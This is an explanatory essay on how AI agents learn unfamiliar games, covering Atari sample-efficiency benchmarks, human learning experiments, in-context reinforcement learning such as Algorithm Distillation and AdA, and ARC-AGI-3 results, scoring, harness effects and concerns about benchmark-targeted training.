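NitroGen's test shows the effect of pretraining most clearly because the two networks were otherwise identical, but it covered only two games.

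### How new the new games were

Luo and colleagues distinguish a new map, a new mode of a familiar game and an entirely new game. A new map usually leaves the controls and rules unchanged. NitroGen seems to handle new maps well. Without fine-tuning, it did about as well in games that generate new levels as in games with fixed levels, which its training videos may have included.

A new mode can change the rewards, the opponents or some of the rules. In earlier Atari experiments, such changes could be enough to make a trained agent fail. New tasks in a familiar game can also require further training. Gamer's developers held out two side quests from Honkai: Star Rail, a game they used heavily in training. The agent initially completed 34% and 48% of the steps they checked, and 80% and 84% after reinforcement learning in the game.

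Most of the new games in this section belong to familiar genres. ASKA is a survival game about Vikings, and so is Valheim, one of the games SIMA 2 trained on. The SIMA Team acknowledges that ASKA shares many skills with the training games, including gathering resources, crafting, building and fighting. Lee and colleagues kept Space Invaders out of training but included Phoenix and Demon Attack, in which the player also moves along the bottom of the screen and shoots at enemies above. Their games also shared the same 18 possible actions, so the network never had to learn new controls.

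The Genie 3 worlds resemble photographs of real places, so they look very different from SIMA 2's training games. Each world is also newly generated, so it can't have appeared in the training data. But walking through a generated street may require much the same actions as walking through one in a game. Success in these worlds is therefore good evidence that the agent can handle a new appearance, but much weaker evidence that it can learn new rules.

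There is much less evidence about new mechanics. NitroGen's gain of only 5% on game-specific tasks suggests that pretraining helped little with them, though that figure comes from one game. Luo and colleagues describe a 2026 study that tested an agent on small browser games absent from its training. The agent succeeded at the first task in 26 of 30 runs in one game and 24 of 30 in another, compared with at most 19 and 12 for the other methods. On a harder second task, its furthest progress was clearly better than theirs in one game (39% against 24%) but slightly worse in the other (58% against 60%).

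It would be unfair to expect an agent to learn a game that has nothing in common with what it already knows, since people do badly at that too, as the most heavily altered version of Dubey and colleagues' platform game showed. A more informative test would keep basic ideas such as objects and goals but combine them under rules new to the agent. ASKA and most of the Atari games are too similar to the agents' training games to provide such a test, but ARC-AGI-3's developers designed its games for that purpose.

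## Learning a new task by trial and error

NitroGen, SIMA 2 and the other agents tested on new games began with recordings of play, a pretrained model or both. An agent that starts from random weights and learns by reinforcement, like the one that finished the platform game, needs neither, but it needs a lot of practice.

### Atari in two hours

Researchers usually let an agent play each Atari game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days without a break. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still reports its main results at 200 million frames.

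Since 2020, a benchmark called Atari 100k has set a much lower limit. An agent may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent sees 400,000 frames per game, or 1.85 hours of play. That is a five-hundredth of the usual amount, and about as long as a person would need to become reasonably good, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Scores are scaled like Gato's expert score, but with a human player in place of the specialist, so 0% is random play and 100% is the human's score.

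EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human on average within this limit. It learns a model that predicts what each action in the game will lead to, and searches through these predictions before it acts. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that it had a mean of 190% of the human score and a median of 116%. DeepMind's older DQN had a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on the same games, after 500 times as much play.

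Another agent, BBF (short for "Bigger, Better, Faster"), learns more from each moment of play by storing its experience and training on it repeatedly, rather than by planning with a model of the game. DQN updates its weights once every four actions, while BBF in its best-performing configuration makes eight updates per action, or 32 times as many. Training this heavily on so little data can make a network fit its early experience too closely, so BBF resets part of its network at intervals. It also learns to predict its own internal description of the next few screens, which gives it something to learn from even when it scores no points.

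The averages hide very uneven results. These percentages come from raw scores in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023):

| Game | EfficientZero | BBF |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 438% | 714% |
| Assault | 200% | 361% |
| Asterix | 306% | 45% |
| Bank Heist | 46% | 97% |
| Amidar | 8% | 14% |
| Alien | 8% | 14% |

EfficientZero beat the human in 14 of the 26 games, and BBF did so in 12. Alien is still hard for algorithms; the best of the five in *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on a newer general-purpose method, scored 1,183 points, while the human scored about 7,100.

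Boxing is the game where pretraining hurt Gato's performance. This may be partly because Boxing is among the easiest Atari games to learn from scratch. If a network can learn a game quickly without pretraining, then pretraining adds little and can still interfere.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tested whether a larger network would learn more from the same two hours. They scored each version by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. Ordinary BBF, with about 39 million weights, scored 84%. Widening its network to about 210 million weights lowered the score to 72%. They then trained five separate BBF networks of the ordinary size and averaged their estimates of how good each action was. This version, with 195 million weights in total, scored 96%.

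Extra weights helped only when the researchers arranged them suitably, which is evidence against the simplest form of the claim that only scale remains. The result doesn't cover cases where the data grow along with the network. The better version also needed eight times as much computing as ordinary BBF. To save computing, Feigenbaum and colleagues ran all three agents with a quarter of BBF's best number of updates, so each might score higher with more. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) also reports that a successor to EfficientZero outperformed BBF with a smaller network and fewer updates.

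By this measure, an agent can now roughly match a person after two hours of play. The benchmark is easier for agents because its 26 games don't require advanced exploration or long memory. Developers have also been testing their algorithms on the same games since 2020. The networks start with no information about the games, but their designers know the games well, and Chollet wanted tests that are new to both.

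A more serious limit is that each agent learns only one game. After an agent has played Boxing for two hours, the researchers start again with random weights for Alien, so nothing it learned carries over. DreamerV3 has the same limit. Luo and colleagues describe it as using one set of training choices for more than 150 tasks, which saves engineers from adjusting the algorithm for each one, but every task still gets its own network.

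*AtariBench* (2026) compares agents trained by reinforcement learning on one game each with general models that process both images and text. Over 30 seconds of play, the specialists ranked first in 14 of 16 games. The general models had no such practice, so the result mainly shows how much practice helps.

### How fast people learn the same games

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to play an Atari game they had never played. Each person played one of four games for at least 15 minutes, with instructions to use the arrow keys and the space bar and work out the rest for themselves. The researchers had picked two games in which people beat a fully trained network, an improved version of DQN, and two in which the network beat people. The first two were Frostbite and Venture, and the other two were Amidar and Stargunner.

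People did better than random play within the first minute. In three of the four games they reached the level of DeepMind's professional games tester within 15 minutes, although the tester had practised each game for two hours. In Amidar, the fourth game, they had made good progress toward that level. In all four games they took only a few minutes to pass the score the network had reached after 115 hours. In Frostbite and Venture they also passed the score it had reached after 920 hours.

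The comparison somewhat favors the people. Their learning curves show each person's best score so far, while the tester's figure is an average over many games. The network also had to learn to see, which adults can already do. Tsividis and colleagues therefore also compared how quickly people and the network improved when starting from the same score.

Later agents have closed much of this gap, but not in every game. After two hours, BBF scored only 14% of the human level in Amidar. The people in the experiment needed less time than that to come close to the tester.

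To find out how people learn so fast, the researchers varied what players knew before they started Frostbite, in which a figure hops across ice floes to build an igloo:

| Condition | Players | Average score in the first game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 71 | 356 |
| Birds, fish and other animals blurred | 63 | 417 |
| Watched someone else play for 86 seconds | 72 | 1,144 |
| Read the instruction manual | 72 | 1,848 |

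Under ordinary conditions, people needed about five minutes of play to reach roughly 1,000 points. Those who had watched the video might have copied the player, but those who had read the manual had no play to copy. Tsividis and colleagues take this as a hint that people build a mental model of how the game works and plan with it.

Blurring the animals in Frostbite made no significant difference, whereas Dubey and colleagues found that players took more than twice as long when plain blocks replaced the objects in their platform game. The two results are compatible because players could still recognise the ice, water and igloo in Frostbite, and knowing about real birds doesn't help much in a game where birds push people.

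### Learning from the records of other learners

Learning some games makes people better at learning others. An agent can do something similar if its training teaches it how to learn, an approach called meta-learning. Researchers hope that the slow adjustment of weights happens only once, and that the network then learns each new task quickly from what is in its context.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, did this by imitation. Their method has three steps:

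1. They run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many related tasks and save everything that happens on each, from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilled ones. Each record contains the observations, the actions and the rewards.
2. They train a transformer to predict the learner's next action from the record up to that point. The context is long enough to hold several episodes.
3. They give the finished transformer a new task and an empty context. It acts, and its own observations, actions and rewards fill the context. Its weights never change.

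The loss is close to Gato's:

L(θ) = − Σ_n Σ_t log p_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t).

Here n indexes the tasks and t the steps, a_t is the learner's action, o_t is its observation at that step, and θ stands for the transformer's weights. The important term is h_{t−1}, the record of everything the learner had previously observed, done and been rewarded for.

The transformer improves because it predicts the actions of a learner that was improving in the records. If the context shows a learner that finds the goal in one episode out of five, its next actions were probably slightly better than that. Predicting them well requires estimating how good the learner is now and what it would do after learning a bit more. When the transformer's own attempts fill the context, the same prediction produces actions slightly better than its earlier ones, which are then added to the context.

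In Dark Room, one of the test tasks, the agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and has to find an invisible goal. It knows its own position and gets a reward only when it stands on the goal square. An episode lasts 20 steps, so the agent can search at most a quarter of the grid before it returns to the middle. If it remembers where it found the goal in an earlier episode, it can walk there in eight steps or fewer.

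The transformer learned to do this, and also learned a version with an invisible key and door. The key and the door can each be on any of 81 squares, which makes 81² = 6,561 possible tasks, fewer than 2,000 of which appeared in training. It also succeeded in a 3D maze with a hidden platform, where its only observations were images.

In these tasks the transformer learned with less practice than the algorithm it imitated. The original algorithm ran up to 100 copies of the agent at once, and every copy benefited from what the others discovered. The record of a single copy therefore showed unusually fast improvement, which the transformer learned to reproduce. Laskin and colleagues got a similar effect when running only one copy by keeping every tenth episode of its record, so each episode improved more on the one before. The original algorithm still reached slightly better final scores, but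 it needed a separate network for every task.

### Why Gato's recordings could not teach this

Laskin and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical transformer on expert play alone, as the closest equivalent to Gato. It did not improve through its own attempts in most tasks. When they filled its context with mediocre play, it kept playing at about that level, whereas the transformer trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly perfect.

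Gato couldn't learn from its own attempts, and its short context and lack of rewards in its input may not be the only reasons. The expert-only transformer had rewards and a long context and still failed, so the training recordings also matter. If they show only good play, the network gets no examples of a player improving.

Training on histories of improvement isn't enough either if the context is too short. In a test of different context lengths, the transformer needed two to four episodes of context to learn nearly as well as possible. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer had trained on play ranging from beginner to expert, but its context was much shorter than one episode.

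| System | Recordings used in training | Rewards in the input | Context covers several episodes | Improves through its own attempts with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | Mostly expert play | No | No | No |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Beginner to expert | Yes | No | No |
| Expert-only transformer | Expert play | Yes | Yes | No, in most tasks |
| Algorithm Distillation | Whole learning histories | Yes | Yes | Yes |

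This is also relevant to the LessWrong objection that a network cannot learn by imitation how to keep learning. The network imitated learners, and it then learned new tasks without any change to its weights. However, in Dark Room it only had to learn the location of one square, which is far from the long-run learning that the objection concerns.

### AdA: practice on billions of tasks

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) taught a network called AdA to learn through rewards instead of imitation. AdA acts in XLand, a 3D world that a program generates. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and a set of rules about objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come near each other. The task can hide some or all of a rule, so the agent has to experiment, and a wrong combination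 may use up an object it needs.

AdA gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory of what happened until the task changes. During training, the team adjusted the weights with Muesli, the algorithm that had also produced Gato's Atari demonstrations. An agent that uses an early trial to find out what a rule does can earn more in later ones, so training favours agents that explore and remember. The weights stay fixed after training, as in Algorithm Distillation.

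The main single-player version of AdA had 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps. At 30 frames a second, that would be more than a century of play even if each step were a single frame. The tasks came from a pool of 25 billion. Most random tasks would have been too easy or too hard to learn anything from, so an automatic curriculum picked tasks at the edge of AdA's ability.

The team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks that it had kept out of training. On more than 80% of them, AdA did better when it had more trials. The team also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand and gave them to both AdA and people. AdA and the people improved at about the same rate from trial to trial, and AdA often improved faster in the first few. In a task where some pairs of objects lead to a dead end, AdA tried combinations in its early trials, found one that worked and then repeated it more and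 more quickly. Eight trials take at most 5 minutes and 20 seconds, and by the eighth AdA had almost caught up with a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks.

Some human players reported that the game lagged, which may have lowered their scores. The team therefore also compared each group with its own best result, and both still improved over a similar number of trials. The comparison measures how fast AdA and people adapt once they are in XLand. It doesn't count the century of practice AdA had already had there, or what the people had learned growing up.

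AdA's results support much of the case for broader training. The team compared agents of the same size trained on either 200 million tasks (combining 4,000 landscapes with 50,000 sets of goals and rules) or the full pool of 25 billion (50,000 landscapes with 500,000 sets). Agents trained on the larger pool did better on new tasks, especially those they found hardest, and the improvement was greater for the larger of two networks. Networks that were larger or had longer memories also scored higher in general and made better use of extra trials.

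These gains depended on the agent's design. A network with a 265-million-weight transformer, trained from scratch, did much worse than one with a 23-million-weight transformer. It overtook the smaller network only when that network guided it through the first 4 billion steps. Transformers, which can look back at particular moments, adapted best, while an ordinary recurrent network, which keeps only a running summary of its past, failed to adapt.

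The 25 billion tasks also vary much less than one might expect from their number, because they combine the same kinds of parts and share the same controls and physics. AdA receives the goal in a code that it learned in training, and it also receives the rules unless they are hidden. Players of Dubey and colleagues' platform game, by contrast, had to find out what the goal was.

### Tasks unlike the training tasks

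AdA failed at one of the hand-written tasks that people could do, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA could learn from demonstrations even though it had never trained with any. When a skilled agent played the first trial for it, AdA did better in the later ones. But early tests confirmed that human demonstrations couldn't make up for what its training tasks lacked.

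Most tests of Algorithm Distillation also stay close to the training tasks. The best exception is a game of chance with ten levers and 100 pulls. In 95% of cases during training, the rewards were more likely to come from odd-numbered levers. In the test, they were more likely to come from even-numbered ones. An agent that had only learned to prefer odd levers would have done badly, but this one did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated. So it had learned a way of searching that still worked when the odds were reversed. The levers and the form of the rewards hadn't changed, though, so the agent was still solving a familiar kind of problem, even though the answer was new.

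Ordinary video games are a much harder target because their episodes are so long. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* lets an Atari episode last up to 30 minutes, which at four frames per action is

30 × 60 × 60 / 4 = 27,000 actions.

If an Atari agent also needed two to four episodes in its context, that context might have to hold 54,000 to 108,000 actions, while Gato's held about 46.

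Some later work on Algorithm Distillation tackles this problem of length. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) points out that learning histories can run to millions of steps, and that a transformer's computation grows with the square of the length. Leaving out most of the history reduces the computation, but learning becomes unstable if too little remains. The paper replaces the transformer with Mamba, a network whose computation grows only in proportion to the length. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) uses recurrent networks for the same method, though AdA's results with an ordinary recurrent network suggest that this won't be easy.

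Longer histories would let such agents learn games that take more than a few seconds. They would probably not have helped AdA with the tool, because its memory already covered the whole task. It lacked practice with anything similar. The survey by Luo and colleagues supports this explanation, since the 120 training set-ups it describes gave little benefit in worlds far from those in training. For tasks of a different kind, an agent needs some knowledge that isn't tied to one simulator, and the obvious source is a language model.

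### An agent that writes down the rules

Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, built an agent that uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and keeps its knowledge of a game as written text. The agent is told which actions are available but not the rules or the aim. It receives a reward of 1 for a win and nothing otherwise.

During a game, the model rates the current position, predicts in words the result of each possible action, and picks the action with the best predicted result. After every five games, it reviews them and revises two documents, a rulebook listing the rules it has inferred and a playbook of advice. Both documents are in its context when the next games begin. In Minesweeper, where the player uncovers squares and must avoid hidden mines, the rulebook came to include the meaning of the numbers on the board, and the playbook included advice against guessing early at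 the edges.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model's weights by reinforcement learning on wins and losses. The agent therefore learned in two ways at once, which makes its main results hard to interpret:

| Game | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Minesweeper (5 by 5 squares, 3 mines) | 54% |
| Sokoban (push one box to its place) | 84% |
| Frozen Lake (cross a 6 by 6 grid with 6 holes) | 97% |

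Without this practice, the same model won only 26% of its Minesweeper games even when the researchers gave it the correct rules, so knowing the rules evidently wasn't the main difficulty. The written rules still mattered. When the researchers trained the agent without a rulebook, it hardly improved, and when they let it write the rules only once, it improved at first and then got worse.

Another experiment separated learning through notes from learning through weight training. The researchers trained the agent on Frozen Lake, froze its weights, and gave it Minesweeper with an empty rulebook, so it could improve only by revising its notes. It reached 46.9%, compared with 53.5% for an agent whose weights had been trained on Minesweeper. An untrained model given the correct rules scored 25.8%, so the frozen agent achieved about three quarters of the other agent's gain over that baseline without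 any weight training on Minesweeper. The researchers report that an agent trained on Minesweeper also learned Frozen Lake with its weights frozen.

Crossing a lake and working out where mines lie are different problems, so this is a bigger change of task than any in the tests of AdA or Algorithm Distillation. Some of the improvement may have come from the training on Frozen Lake, which could have made the model better at reasoning in general. The untrained model used for comparison had the rules but couldn't keep notes, so the result doesn't show how much the training and the notes each contributed. The success rate did rise during play while the weights stayed fixed, which is good evidence that the notes helped.

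Whether written notes are the best form of memory seems to depend on the game. Luo and colleagues describe S3Gym, a 2026 test in seven text-based games that compared summaries of past attempts with the full records. Summaries worked well when a general strategy was enough, but in games where the right move depends on the exact situation, agents could do better with more of the original record. A rule can also be wrong without the model detecting the error. Another system in the survey, Twin, writes its theory of a game as a computer program, which it can run on past moves to check whether the results match.

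The agent's rulebook starts empty, but Qwen3-4B, the model that writes it, had already been trained on a great deal of text, so Wang and colleagues' description of the agent as a blank slate is only partly true. Minesweeper is so well known that this text very probably included material about it, and the model may have recognised the rules when numbers appeared on a grid of hidden squares. Telling recognition from discovery would require testing such an agent on a game that nobody had written about when its pretraining ended.

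## Language models in games that come without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop in 2024, set up its own studio to make games that no model could have read about. It released them in March 2026 as a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. Its accompanying paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, of which 25 are public and 110 are kept private for testing.

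### What the player gets

A human player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a language model receives the same grid as text. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or what counts as winning. In their prompt, language models are told only that they are playing a game, that they should try to win, and how to send their moves. A player therefore has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

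Each game has at least six levels. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. In one public game, random key presses would win the first level about once in 355 attempts. For other levels, the designers generally rejected any that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The games rely on the same core knowledge as Chollet's earlier grid puzzles. A level may depend, for example, on gravity, symmetry or whether one shape is inside another. The designers left out language, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Unlike the people who recognised the key in Dubey and colleagues' platform game, a player of ARC-AGI-3 would have to discover that one shape opens another.

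The designers also wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from each other. They compared pairs of games by writing programs to solve them. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This test applies Chollet's idea that shared knowledge makes a solution shorter.

### How people did

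The foundation tested candidate games on members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and got through about nine games on average. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two of ten testers completed every level. For many games, six or more did. The figure doesn't show that a typical person could solve all of them. Some testers probably failed for lack of patience, since the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes and testers had at least 20 minutes per game.

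### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 scores a player on how many actions they need, in comparison with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. The score for one level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, which ARC Prize sets at the median number of actions among testers who completed the level. A level the model doesn't complete scores zero.

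If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the score is (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. Squaring the ratio makes wasted actions expensive:

| Actions by the model (human baseline: 10) | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

In official tests, a model would rarely reach the last row. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the median number of actions humans take on a level. If that median is 10, a model that needs 100 actions is stopped at 50 and gets nothing.

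A model that uses fewer actions than the baseline earns a small bonus. The paper's text caps a level's score at 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15, which allows about 132%. The difference matters little because the bonus can only make up for levels where the model used more actions than the baseline, and no game can score more than 100%.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. A model that matches the human baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21, or 48%. A model that completes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each scores only 25%, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model failed to finish the games.

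The rule was stricter at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a baseline set by the second-best of ten players, with no bonus for beating it. Even under the present rule, the average person scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs of human play on the public games that the average tester scored 48%. Many testers lost points by taking more actions than the baseline, and others by not finishing.

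### From under 1% to nearly 100%

Before the launch, ARC Prize ran a contest on preview games and based the final scores on three hidden games. The winner was a small image network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58%, mostly by trying a great many actions to find a winning combination.

Large language models did much worse at first. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four that ARC Prize tested for the launch, with 0.50%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 then set a record of about 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

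Scores rose sharply over the summer. The table shows ARC Prize's own measurements on 55 "semi-private" games, which it keeps secret but has to send to a company's servers when testing that company's model.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.2% |
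| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | OpenAI | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | OpenAI | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 100% |

The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's results list, which doesn't give the harness for each score. Its figure of 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's result with the Provider Adapter, so the later scores close to 100% may also come from harnesses of that kind. If so, comparing them with Astra's 62.7% would be unfair.

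ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra described the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. This resembles the rulebook that Wang and colleagues' agent wrote for Minesweeper, except that nobody had published the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

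The best AI models generally couldn't learn an unfamiliar game in March 2026, but by September they could. Many other models still can't. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October, scored 0.42% on the games. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games. A model that can work out a rule from given examples evidently may not be able to discover the rules of a game by playing it.

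### What the model remembers between moves

Astra's two scores came from the same model on the same games, and most of the gap between them comes from what each harness lets the model remember. Reasoning effort differed slightly, but with both at maximum effort the gap is almost as large, at 62.7% against 98.6%.

A model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so whatever it learns about a game has to be in its input on the next turn. On each turn, the model reasons privately, sometimes at length, before sending a reply that contains its move. The Standard harness passes on any notes in the reply but discards the private reasoning. The Provider Adapter preserves the reasoning between turns. When the record grows too long, the adapter also replaces the older part with a summary, a step called *compaction*.

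A model might click on a red square, see a wall disappear, and reason that red squares open walls and that the blue shape can now get through. If its reply contains only the click, then under the Standard harness it has to work this out again on the next turn. A model can avoid this by writing itself a good note, but it has to judge in advance what it will need. ARC Prize later changed the wording of its original prompt because models differed in how they responded to it.

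OpenAI's researchers investigated these effects in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had puzzled them. They found that the official harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every action. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most

175,000 / 4,096 ≈ 43 grids.

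Gato could hold about that many moments of play for an Atari game. People needed around 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so a model could lose the start of a level before reaching the end.

The researchers then ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings that OpenAI already used in its products. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. Both settings were used together, so the figures don't show how much each one contributed. OpenAI also had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this result.

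The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI's figure was for the public games, however, and Opus 5's was for the semi-private ones. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with the new settings, its semi-private score would be

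38.3% × 7.8 / 13.3 ≈ 22%,

which is below Opus 5's score. The article also raised the question of whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the official scores from July weren't quite comparable either.

ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort. The costs are what it would have paid at retail prices.

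| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

More reasoning helped a lot with the Standard harness and made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Reasoning more on each turn seems to make up for some of the lost memory. The small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. More reasoning also lowered the total cost, because the model needed fewer moves.

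The Standard harness treats all models alike, which is an advantage when comparing models from different companies. But the Provider Adapter result is better evidence on whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because people keep their thoughts from one move to the next, and a human tester who had to forget them each time would presumably do badly too.

### Harnesses that contain human ideas

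Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no added information about the games, whereas other harnesses contain strategies that people worked out for this benchmark. In his reply to OpenAI's experiment, Chollet ruled out harnesses that developers had built for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer could use, as long as ARC Prize reported them and the costs.

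ARC Prize had already found that a specialised harness could help much more in some games than in others. It hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games. A team at Duke University let the model write Python code to search its record of past moves, and the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people needed. ARC Prize then tried the harness on the other public games with Opus 4.6. The harness raised the score from 0% to 97.1% in a version of the game TR87, but the score in BP35 stayed at 0%.

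Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that *ARC-AGI-3* names as the researchers' targets, so by that account the harness carried over to one new game (TR87) and failed on another (BP35). The paper nevertheless takes these results as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over from games their designers have seen to games they haven't, and The Decoder's launch article describes TR87 as a known game. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could understand the grid and send valid moves, so its score of zero without help must have had some other cause.

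Several software companies have since reported near-perfect scores with their own harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* collects such results, but they are self-reported and use the public games, which anyone can study beforehand. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with tools for searching files and running code. The Decoder reported that in ARC Prize's own tests, models had completed only six of the 25 public games by the time Opus 5 was released, so the claimed score would be a large improvement with no change to the weights.

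*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent that used GPT-5.6 to win all 183 public levels. A second agent, using Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 96.42% after learning from manuals that the GPT-5.6 agent had written, so the games were no longer new to it. The result is evidence that one model can use knowledge that another has written down, but it is weak evidence of how well the smaller model would explore a game by itself.

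Adding components to an agent doesn't always help. ARC Prize also runs a competition for open-source entries on a separate set of private games. The agent that took third place in June 2026 had one component that generated several possible moves and another that chose between them, but according to ARC Prize, its best run had both switched off.

### Did the developers train on similar games?

Memory can't explain the whole rise in scores. Even with the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier under the official harness of the time. Newer models may be better at understanding unfamiliar systems, but their developers may also have trained them on games much like these.

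The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how such training could work for the older grid puzzles:

1. A developer asks a model to invent many new puzzles in the same style.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the process.

A model trained on millions of puzzles may have practised on one that closely resembles a private test puzzle, even if nobody leaked the test. ARC Prize believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers. Gemini's training data clearly included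 ARC material, but this could have come from public web pages as well as from deliberate practice, so the result is weaker evidence that Google targeted the benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for in this way. Its private games share few mechanics with the public ones, so copies of the public games would be a poor guide to the test. But the format is public, including the grid, the colours and the possible actions, and preview games had been available since July 2025. A company could have generated many varied training games in this format, and ARC Prize tests commercial models through an interface that doesn't show how they were trained.

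ARC Prize relies partly on incentives to discourage companies from training specifically for its benchmark. Its testing policy requires commercial providers to earn more than $10 million a month, on the reasoning that companies with many paying customers are under pressure to build models that work well in general. This offers some protection, but a company of that size can also easily afford to train for a prominent benchmark.

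The policy also requires companies to agree not to keep the semi-private games. Under the policy, ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games over time. Developers can train on the public games, so a narrowing gap between the two scores may mean that the semi-private games have leaked.

This check is hard to interpret at the moment. According to the paper, the public games are easier, and early results are consistent with that. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them and about 1.4% on the semi-private games. But according to a later version of the testing policy, the public games are harder and models should score higher on the semi-private ones. Under the policy's reasoning, a reversal like that could be a warning sign, but it could also reflect a better estimate of how difficult the games are for capable models. Once models score close to 100% on both sets, comparing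 their scores reveals very little.

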